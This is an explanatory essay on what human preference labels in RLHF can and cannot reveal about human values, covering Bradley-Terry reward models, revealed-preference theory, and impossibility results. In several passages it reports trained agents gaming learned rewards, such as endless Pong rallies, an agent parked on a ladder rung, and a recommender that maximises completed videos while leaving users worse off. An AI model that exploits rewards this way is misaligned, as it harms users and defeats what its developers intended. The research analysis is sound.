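# What human choices can and cannot tell an AI about human values

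## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare answers from a language model, a second model converts the comparisons into a numerical score, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method works with modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants then applied it to text. Developers often describe the aim as teaching a system human preferences or human values, but they collect records of which of two outputs somebody picked. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much anyone can infer about a person from such records.

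In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical example in which he asked two chatbots, with the same prompt, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser, opens on a bowl of curved glass and plays on the fish's three-second memory. If a paid worker reads both and clicks on the couplets, that click, stored with the prompt and the two poems, is a preference label. It doesn't record why the worker chose the couplets or show that they are any good, since the worker may have disliked both poems. Some companies also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with each end meaning that one of the two answers was far better. But Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the developers reduced these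 ratings to a binary signal before training on them.

### From the click to the score

The best-documented early use of such labels on a general assistant is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave a label for every pair of answers, so four answers yielded six labels and nine yielded thirty-six. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.

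To get from picks to numbers they needed an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, and the chance that a person picks one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A to a given prompt:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

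The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person picks A. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate who will win. If the two poems have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being picked. If 75% of picks go to the couplets, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score difference is ln 3, about 1.10. If 99% do, the odds are 99 to 1 and the score difference is ln 99, about 4.60.

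The scores start out arbitrary, and training moves them toward values that fit the labels. The measure of misfit, the loss, is for each label

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected),

with P taken from the formula above. It is near zero when the reward model already gave the actual pick a high probability, and large when it gave that pick a low one. Suppose 100 people label the goldfish pair and 75 of them click on the couplets. A gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 4.60 gives 1.16, because the 25 dissenting clicks then count as near-impossible events. At a gap of 1.10 the average is 0.56, and no other gap does better: the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the actual share.

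A click has more effect the less probable the reward model had rated it. It pushes the gap up or down with a strength of one minus that probability, so a click on the couplets has a strength of 0.5 when the poems are level and only 0.01 when the gap is already 4.60. At that gap, a click on the other poem would have a strength of 0.99. The example uses a hundred labels for simplicity. A reward model generalises across prompts, so its score for a goldfish poem depends mostly on clicks about other texts.

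Only score differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every goldfish poem, and subtracting 2 from every answer to some question about tax, would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The differences within a prompt are identifiable, meaning that unlimited labels would determine them, but the overall level of each prompt's scores is not. A goldfish poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1.

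The error can be large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of an engine that its owner can keep or replace. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the true reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. Rawat computes the rewards implied by a system trained on preferences between the two actions. The gaps between keeping and replacing are exactly right, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high. But the implied reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high, so the worse situation has the higher reward.

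### From the score to the trained system

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and no human labels, so the contractors' judgment entered only through the reward model. The researchers also penalized the model for moving away from its starting version, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text that people labelled. Christiano and colleagues saw the same problem in an earlier experiment. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

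The penalty also determines how much a label counts. In the ideal solution that Rawat sets out, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the weight of the penalty. The scores of the two goldfish poems differ by 1.10, so if β is 1, the odds of the couplets over the looser poem triple. If β is 0.1, they grow by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Real training only approximates this solution, but under a light penalty a system may write almost nothing but couplets, even though only three people in four preferred them. Direct preference optimisation, a later shortcut, uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and ideal solution to train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

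### When choices fit a utility function

The idea of deriving a scale from people's choices is much older than RLHF. Economists of the early twentieth century explained what consumers buy by supposing that they maximise utility, which nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Under his consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, she never buys the second basket when she can afford the first. Rawat traces this idea through the work of Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits a utility function if and only if it contains no cycles of a certain kind. Economists still use Varian's 1982 tests.

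Without prices and budgets, two conditions remain. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, we can build a utility function by setting each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as. A better option then always gets a higher number. For infinitely many options, the proof needs a further condition, roughly that small changes in an option do not cause sudden changes in preference. Without transitivity, no such function exists. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number must be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible.

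Labelling procedures can hide a failure of completeness. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, but kept the ties and left the incomparable pairs out of the database. The reward model was therefore fitted to judgments that looked complete, whether or not the raters' preferences were.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes more than consistency. A utility function built by counting fixes only the order of the answers, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. In a reward model, the gaps between scores are also fixed. They come from how often people pick each answer, and they have to add up. If 75% of people pick A over B and 75% pick B over C, each gap is about 1.10, so the gap between A and C must be about 2.20, which means 90% must pick A over C. Real people's choices may well not fit this pattern. It is a separate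 question whether such a gap also measures how much the better answer matters to anyone.

Lambert argues that essentially none of the textbook conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options are complex. This is a weak objection to using reward models, since a score can predict labels usefully without fitting them exactly. It is a stronger objection to treating the score as a person's utility, which would be a problem even if every rater were perfectly consistent, because the labels come from many people. A 75% share for the couplets could mean that every rater wavers and picks them three times in four, or that three quarters of the raters always pick them and the rest never do. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases, but in the second it doesn't describe any individual rater's preferences.

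### Choice, preference, value and welfare

Much of the confusion about what reward models represent comes from treating "choice", "preference", "value" and "welfare" as interchangeable. A choice is a single act, such as the worker's click on the couplets when one other poem was on the screen. A preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another, and she may have it even if nobody asks her to choose. A value, in the sense used here, is a standard she would use to judge things, such as that a poem should not be glib. Her values may conflict with her preferences, and she can also have preferences about her own preferences. Welfare is how well her life goes, which neither poem is likely to affect much.

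The InstructGPT labels show how far the first two can diverge. The contractors were judging answers to other people's prompts, and their instructions were to infer what the writer of the prompt had wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore pick an answer in the first stage and reject a similar one in the second with no change in her own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The word "stated" is apt in the sense economists use it. They infer a revealed preference from what someone chooses, and a stated preference from what she says she would choose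 or pay. A label is a real choice, but it resembles a survey answer because the contractor doesn't receive the thing she picks.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 to inferring people's preferences from their choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, take up his objection and add one about vocabulary. Papers on RLHF switch between two meanings of "value": in reinforcement learning, a number that an algorithm updates to estimate future reward, and in ethics, a moral principle. Conclusions about welfare also need a separate argument. Rawat holds that training on preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning that there are grounds for tying it to something in the people who supplied the labels.

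### What labels do well, and where people still supply them

The labels are still useful because people can often recognise a good result that they could neither produce nor define. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but a formula that rewards a backflip is hard to write. Instead, they watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

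The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training labels preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Contractors who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the labels evidently reflected preferences that other people at least partly shared. The training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

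Human labels are now one of several sources of training signal. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward the system for a correct result or a passed test. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Developers can also create some preference pairs without a judge. For example, they can ask a model to describe the ocean in lower case only, ask again without that condition, and automatically mark the first answer as better. In other cases, a language model judges the answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human labels about harmlessness with a model's comparisons based on a short list of written principles, and other developers have used an off-the-shelf model to label pairs directly. The resulting preferences come from the principles and whatever went into the judging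 model and, as Rawat points out, no longer trace back to a sample of people.

People still compare answers when the choice depends on taste or tone. Companies buy these labels from specialist vendors, and Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. Chat products also show users two answers side by side and record which one they pick, sometimes for training and sometimes only to compare models. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods its developers used to collect it.

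## Can choices separate what people want from what they believe and get wrong?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, an observer who knows what is in the glass sees him choose petrol, but nobody would conclude that he likes petrol. His choice came from both his desire for gin and his false belief that the petrol was gin.

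Labellers can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long goldfish remember things. One answer is three seconds, the popular figure, and the other is months, which is correct. A labeller who wants chatbots to tell the truth but believes the popular figure chooses the first answer. A labeller who knows it is false but likes the familiar story chooses it too, so their labels are identical. If most labellers choose this way, the false answer gets the higher score, and more labels from the same people would make that score more precise without correcting it.

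### Wants and planners

The difficulty is general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. It contains everything else that affects what the person does, including biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. A fully rational planner picks the action with the most reward, and an anti-rational one picks the action with the least. The observer sees only the behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she already knows what the person would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching.

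Even then, very different pairs fit. The goldfish label has at least four explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for "three seconds" | Reward for "months" | Planner | Answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the familiar story | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | "Three seconds" |
| Dislikes the familiar story and always acts against his own wishes | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | "Three seconds" |
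| Wants the truth and is misinformed | 0 | 1 | Aims for the higher reward but mistakes which answer has it | "Three seconds" |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks "three seconds" whatever the rewards | "Three seconds" |

The first two rows are a rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R. The anti-rational agent minimises its reward, and minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so the two act alike in every situation, however many actions there are. The last row contains what they call the trivial proof of their first theorem. For any behaviour and any reward function, a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour is compatible with both, so behaviour by itself rules out no reward function.

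Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them leaves the best action unchanged. Others disappear if the observer can watch a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between what people want and what they get wrong remains however much the observer sees, and acting on the wrong reward function can lead to large losses. Whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function consistent with everything the person does makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the paper, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions can stand in for each other. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour are not interchangeable, because a system that maximised R would do the opposite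 of one that maximised −R.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the anti-rational explanation by preferring simpler accounts. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the true pair can be turned into one for the reversed pair by adding little more than two minus signs, so the explanation in which a person wants the exact opposite is at most slightly more complex.

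A preference for simple explanations may even favour one on which the person wants nothing. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function also generates the person's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A pair whose planner ignores rewards is almost as simple as that limit allows. The true explanation is a good deal more complex, because it has to specify the size of each of the person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce that difference and many others like it.

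The result about minus signs is a proof, although it holds only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. The claim that the true account is more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments. The paper also gives no reason to suspect that anyone is anti-rational. People who watch the man drink petrol know what he wanted because they bring assumptions about human beings to what they see.

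### When the choice depends on the menu

Economists who worked with revealed preference hoped to avoid such assumptions by asking only whether a shopper's purchases were consistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that this idea is confused because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

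In his example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She would enjoy the apple but declines because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. Her choices imply that she prefers having nothing to having the apple when there is only one, but prefers the apple when there are two. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because adding another option reverses her ranking of the original two. Once we know about her manners, her choices are consistent.

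Critics replied that the example misdescribes the options. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and if the record distinguishes them, the reversal disappears. The new description only has to mention the number of apples left, not manners. But someone has to decide to include the number of apples and leave out the colour of the basket, and that decision depends on what the guest cares about. If every feature of the menu counted, no two choices would be between the same options, so no choice could conflict with another.

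The problem matters for preference labels because they nearly always come from menus of two. Another of Sen's characters always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Given two slices, she takes the smaller, so a reward model trained on her pairwise choices would score small slices above large ones and predict every pair correctly. If the model then chose for her from ten slices, it would pick the smallest, but she would have taken the second largest. Reinforcement learning is similar to the ten-slice case because it uses a score learned from pairs to select among an enormous number of possible answers. How often labellers' tastes in answers depend on the menu in this way is an empirical question.

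### How the assumed chooser changes the reward

Every method of learning rewards from labels has to assume some planner. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats people's errors as random. When people compare sequences of actions, such as clips of a robot or a game, the method also needs a rule for scoring a whole sequence. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers after them, added up the rewards in the sequence.

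Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips differently. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its summed reward is higher, but most people would prefer the second clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

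regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given position onwards.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so V at the start is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed reward is −2 in both clips, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that about 98% of people will pick the first clip.

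If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed rewards, it can explain their choices by attaching extra reward to positions near the goal. It then treats a means to the goal as an end in itself. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) finds this in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People evidently preferred clips that showed progress up the ladder, and the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

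Van Roy shows with an example that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous. An agent waits a long time to reach a doorway, where each step has a reward of −1. Beyond the doorway is a large prize, after which the agent returns to the waiting area. If the wait averages 100 steps and the prize is worth 1,000, going through every time earns about 9.8 per step. But if the learned reward for each step in the doorway is 50, a twentieth of the prize, standing there appears to earn 50 per step and going through only about 10. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore never leaves the doorway, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

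Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels generated by regret would identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings, such as when each clip is a single step. They also collected labels from people on a simple grid game, and the regret model predicted those labels better and led to better play. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a field they don't know well. It also assumes that they prefer a good decision with bad luck to a bad decision with good luck, so that a winning lottery ticket counts as a mistake if it was a bad bet. If a labeller preferred the clip with the winning ticket, the label wouldn't show whether they had misjudged the odds or cared only about the money.

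### False beliefs about what comes next

The regret model also assumes that the labeller's beliefs about the environment are correct. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid and a person who wants it to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, away from the treasure. In clip B it takes two steps towards it. The person prefers A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The left side is actually a dead end. If an AI system models the grid correctly and assumes that she does too, it will infer from her choice that something on the left is worth a large reward, when she chose A only because of her false belief about the grid.

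Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards earned during the clip plus the person's estimate of what will follow from its last position. The algorithm learns both the rewards and this estimate, which may be wrong, from the person's labels. It can separate them because a reward counts every time a clip passes through a position, while the estimate counts only at the position where the clip ends. If the person thinks the left edge is a shortcut, she will favour clips that end there, but a clip that passes through the edge and continues gets no credit for that belief. Comparisons between clips that end in the same position therefore depend only on rewards.

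A reward function recovered in this way provably expresses the person's true goals, even if her beliefs are false. The proof needs two axioms. Her preferences about complete futures must fit some reward function, and her preferences between clips must agree with her preferences between the futures she imagines following from them. She must also imagine those futures in a stable way from clip to clip, and believe that no clip permanently affects how the world goes. A labeller who learned halfway through the session that the grid has a dead end would violate the stability condition. Her labels might then fit poorly, but no one could tell from the poor fit whether her beliefs or her goals had changed.

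This is the most complete separation of wants from beliefs in the literature on preference labels, but it doesn't help with the goldfish case. When people compare two finished answers, the score for each answer adds its reward to whatever they expect to follow from it, and there is no longer clip that could separate the two. The worker is also wrong about the answer in front of her, while the treasure hunter sees the robot's moves correctly and is wrong only about what comes next.

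### Differences that people overlook

The worker who clicks on a false answer may hold no settled belief on the subject. She may just have failed to check. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models labellers whose attention is scarce and who notice fluency, length and confidence more easily than errors. The log odds of a pick are

default + attention × (difference in reward),

where the reward is what the labeller would assign after careful thought, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Both attention and default can vary from one pair to the next.

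People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. The second case is more dangerous because a subtly misleading answer would count as nearly as good as an honest one.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantages over B and C are hard to see. If 60% of people pick A over B, 60% pick A over C and 88% pick B over C, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair gives B a score of about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. B scores higher than A because it beats C by such a wide margin, although A wins both of its comparisons. More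 labels of the same kind would not correct the order. A larger reward model would not correct it either, because any set of rewards can fit the same labels when defaults and attention are free to vary. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with inattention in place of anti-rationality.

Xing looked for traces of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that one model beats another equal the difference in their scores, so the log odds around any loop of models must sum to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds came from loops that did not sum to zero, which no set of scores can reproduce. Chance alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and it weakens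 when ties count as half a win for each side. It also may not come from uneven attention, because the votes pool many visitors and many kinds of question, and a mixture of people with perfectly steady tastes can also produce such loops.

### Modest assumptions about error

Despite their results, Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope of learning what people want. They call for "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation can't supply, and hope that a few of these plus plenty of data would be enough. They argue that people must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and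 is not enjoying it, and that moral values matter more than tastes. The second is an ethical judgment, and people who reject it would infer different preferences from the same behavior.

The weakest useful assumption is that people mostly choose what they want. For the goldfish label, this rules out the worker who always acts against his own wishes and the one who wants nothing. But it doesn't distinguish the worker who likes the familiar story from the one who is misinformed, since both are reasonable people pursuing what they want. It also leaves open which departures from reason are errors. A person who takes a drink he had resolved to refuse may have shown weakness of will, or he may have changed his mind.

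In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender, each user has five preferences and five irrationalities, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video depends equally on how well it matches each set, so a record of finished videos could not reveal which five features are the preferences. A recommender that knew both sets and aimed only at completed videos got users to finish about 77% of them, while one that chose the videos users would most enjoy got them to finish about 46%. On a scale where zero meant the user might as well have done something else, users' enjoyment was about −2.4 with the first recommender and about +3 with the second. These results come from a formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they don't measure how real viewers divide between enjoyment and compulsion, but they show that a system can predict behaviour very well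 and still leave people worse off than if they had done something else.

### Other kinds of evidence

A developer could ask the goldfish worker how long she thinks goldfish remember things, or tell her the correct answer and see whether she changes her click. If she does, she probably wanted the truth. We would find out about the man with the petrol in the same way, and in ordinary life this works well. It still relies on an assumption about her, because what people say is also behaviour. She might change her click out of deference to the person correcting her, or report a belief that she made up when asked.

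Xing recommends recording how long people take to decide. He reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times contained some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice contained almost none. Developers could use response times to separate pairs that are nearly tied from pairs that only look that way. But the experiment tested eyesight, and the difference between the bars was visible to everyone. A worker who misses the error in a fluent answer may click quickly and feel sure of it. To interpret her response times, a developer would need to know how they relate to her attention, and her choices do not reveal that.

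### Making labellers fit the model

Developers can also keep the preference model and influence how labellers choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They taught the subjects these values and asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some subjects also saw each route's summed reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these numbers before they began. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from the control wording, "Which path do you prefer?", to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choices based on summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choices based on regret.

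| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Labels closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Number shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
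| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the numbers worked, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which a developer is trying to find out. Training worked within one game. Regret training didn't carry over to a new game, which may have been due to fatigue, since those subjects reported more trouble concentrating. The untrained subjects also fitted the regret model fairly well already, which left less to gain. Rewording the question takes little effort and had small effects. In a further experiment, with ten people per group and a game that involved chance, neither of two new questions moved labels significantly towards the model it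 was meant to encourage. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them significantly towards the regret model instead.

Most of the groups were very small, and the tests compare labels rather than people, so a few unusual subjects could have strongly affected the results. The last column of the table is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a significance test. Still, training and the displayed numbers had such large effects that people with the same information about the rewards will almost certainly label differently under different instructions.

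Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results in the delivery game because they had set the rewards. A company that collects labels on chatbot answers has no known rewards to check against. If it trains its workers to follow its model of how people choose, their labels will fit the model better even if the model was wrong about how they chose before the training. The company will then lose the poor fit that might have exposed the wrong assumption. The method also cannot supply knowledge that the labellers lack. If the company asked which goldfish answer was more accurate, the worker who merely likes the familiar story would probably switch to "months", but the one who believes it would choose "three seconds" again.

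## Can pairwise choices show how much something matters?

When a labeller picks the better of two answers, her choice doesn't show how much better it is, even if she has all the facts and makes no mistakes. Her choice is ordinal information, which gives only the order of the answers. Cardinal information would also show the size of the difference between them. Developers need cardinal information to make trade-offs in training, where a change that improves some of a model's answers often makes others worse.

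Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A answers a medical question correctly, while model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two prompts both models are right, but B's spelling and style are slightly better. Suppose the person whose preferences the developer wants to satisfy values the improvements like this:

| Prompt | Better answer | Value of the improvement |
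|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Model A | 100 |
| First style prompt | Model B | 0.2 |
| Second style prompt | Model B | 0.2 |

Two of the three comparisons favour B, but her own values favour A by 100 to 0.4. An algorithm that receives only the three labels has no basis for treating the medical one differently.

Real training involves such trade-offs too. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts rose.

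How much better one outcome is than another matters even for a single prompt if the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the risk is worth taking only if the drop from mediocre to catastrophic is less than 99 times the gain from mediocre to good. Everyone ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but that order doesn't show how large the drop and the gain are, so it can't settle whether to take the risk.

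### Identical labels, opposite preferences

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to ordinal labels can always pick the best of the available models. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better-written answer to a request for a poem.
2. Take two people, Ann and Ben, who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. Ann runs a health service and cares more about the medical question, so she prefers the first model. Ben runs a site for novelists, where a fictional doctor's mistake hardly matters, and he prefers the second.
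3. Ask both of them to compare any answers to the same prompt, as often as you like. They always pick the same answer, so their labels are identical.
4. An algorithm that receives only these labels and the two models must return the same model for both people. Whichever it returns, one of them would have preferred the other.

Ann and Ben can be two sets of priorities that a single developer might have, rather than two people, and Whitfill and Slocum prefer to read the theorem this way. So the difficulty doesn't come from disagreement between labellers, nor from mistakes or a shortage of data.

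This limit arises because each comparison stays within one prompt. If we asked Ann and Ben to choose between the two models as wholes, their answers would differ. Choices between gambles would also work. If someone is just willing to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a good result instead of a certain mediocre one, she has shown that the drop from mediocre to catastrophe matters about 99 times as much to her as the gain from mediocre to good. Pairwise choices can therefore show how much something matters, but the usual preference labels don't, because they compare two finished answers to one prompt. Comparing whole models is slow. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots.

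The theorem doesn't establish how often the labels mislead. If one model is better on every prompt, or if all the improvements matter about equally, labels are enough to find the best model. Labels also don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, but this doesn't affect which model is best. The developer needs the gaps between scores on different prompts to be in the same units.

### How large the loss can be

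*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that using cheap preference labels can make a model much worse than it could have been. The paper treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, that it learned before preference training. In this account, further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which query.

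They assume ideal labeling conditions, in which the developer has unlimited computing power and can make unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two strategies on any query. The restrictive assumption is that there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal categories for sorting queries, so the model must treat many different queries alike. For any model and any training algorithm, there is then some set of values for which the best attainable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the values of the strategies add up to 1 on every query, which prevents a few queries from dominating the total.

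A simplified version of the proof uses a model that has 100 strategies and can't tell queries apart. The queries fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 gives the best answers in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order. The algorithm learns these rankings and settles on some mix of strategies. At least one of the first ten strategies, say strategy 7, is used no more than a tenth of the time.

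Only now do we choose the values. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model's average value is at most about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

If it used strategy 7 every time, the average would be

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51. The full proof covers models that can partly sort their queries, by mixing the groups so thoroughly that no sorting open to the model would separate them.

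These factors describe a worst case, because the values in the proof are chosen after the algorithm's behavior is known. They don't predict how a real model would do, since nobody knows how many strategies a real model has. Researchers also still debate whether reinforcement learning only redistributes existing abilities, as Zhao and colleagues assume. But the theorem does show that collecting enough clean comparisons won't always bring a developer close to the best model.

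The same paper suggests reducing the loss by adding a few cardinal judgments, which are judgments of how good or bad an option is. According to a result from voting theory, this can keep the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number of judgments needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Each judgment could be as simple as flagging an especially bad answer.

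### Choice frequencies as a measure of strength

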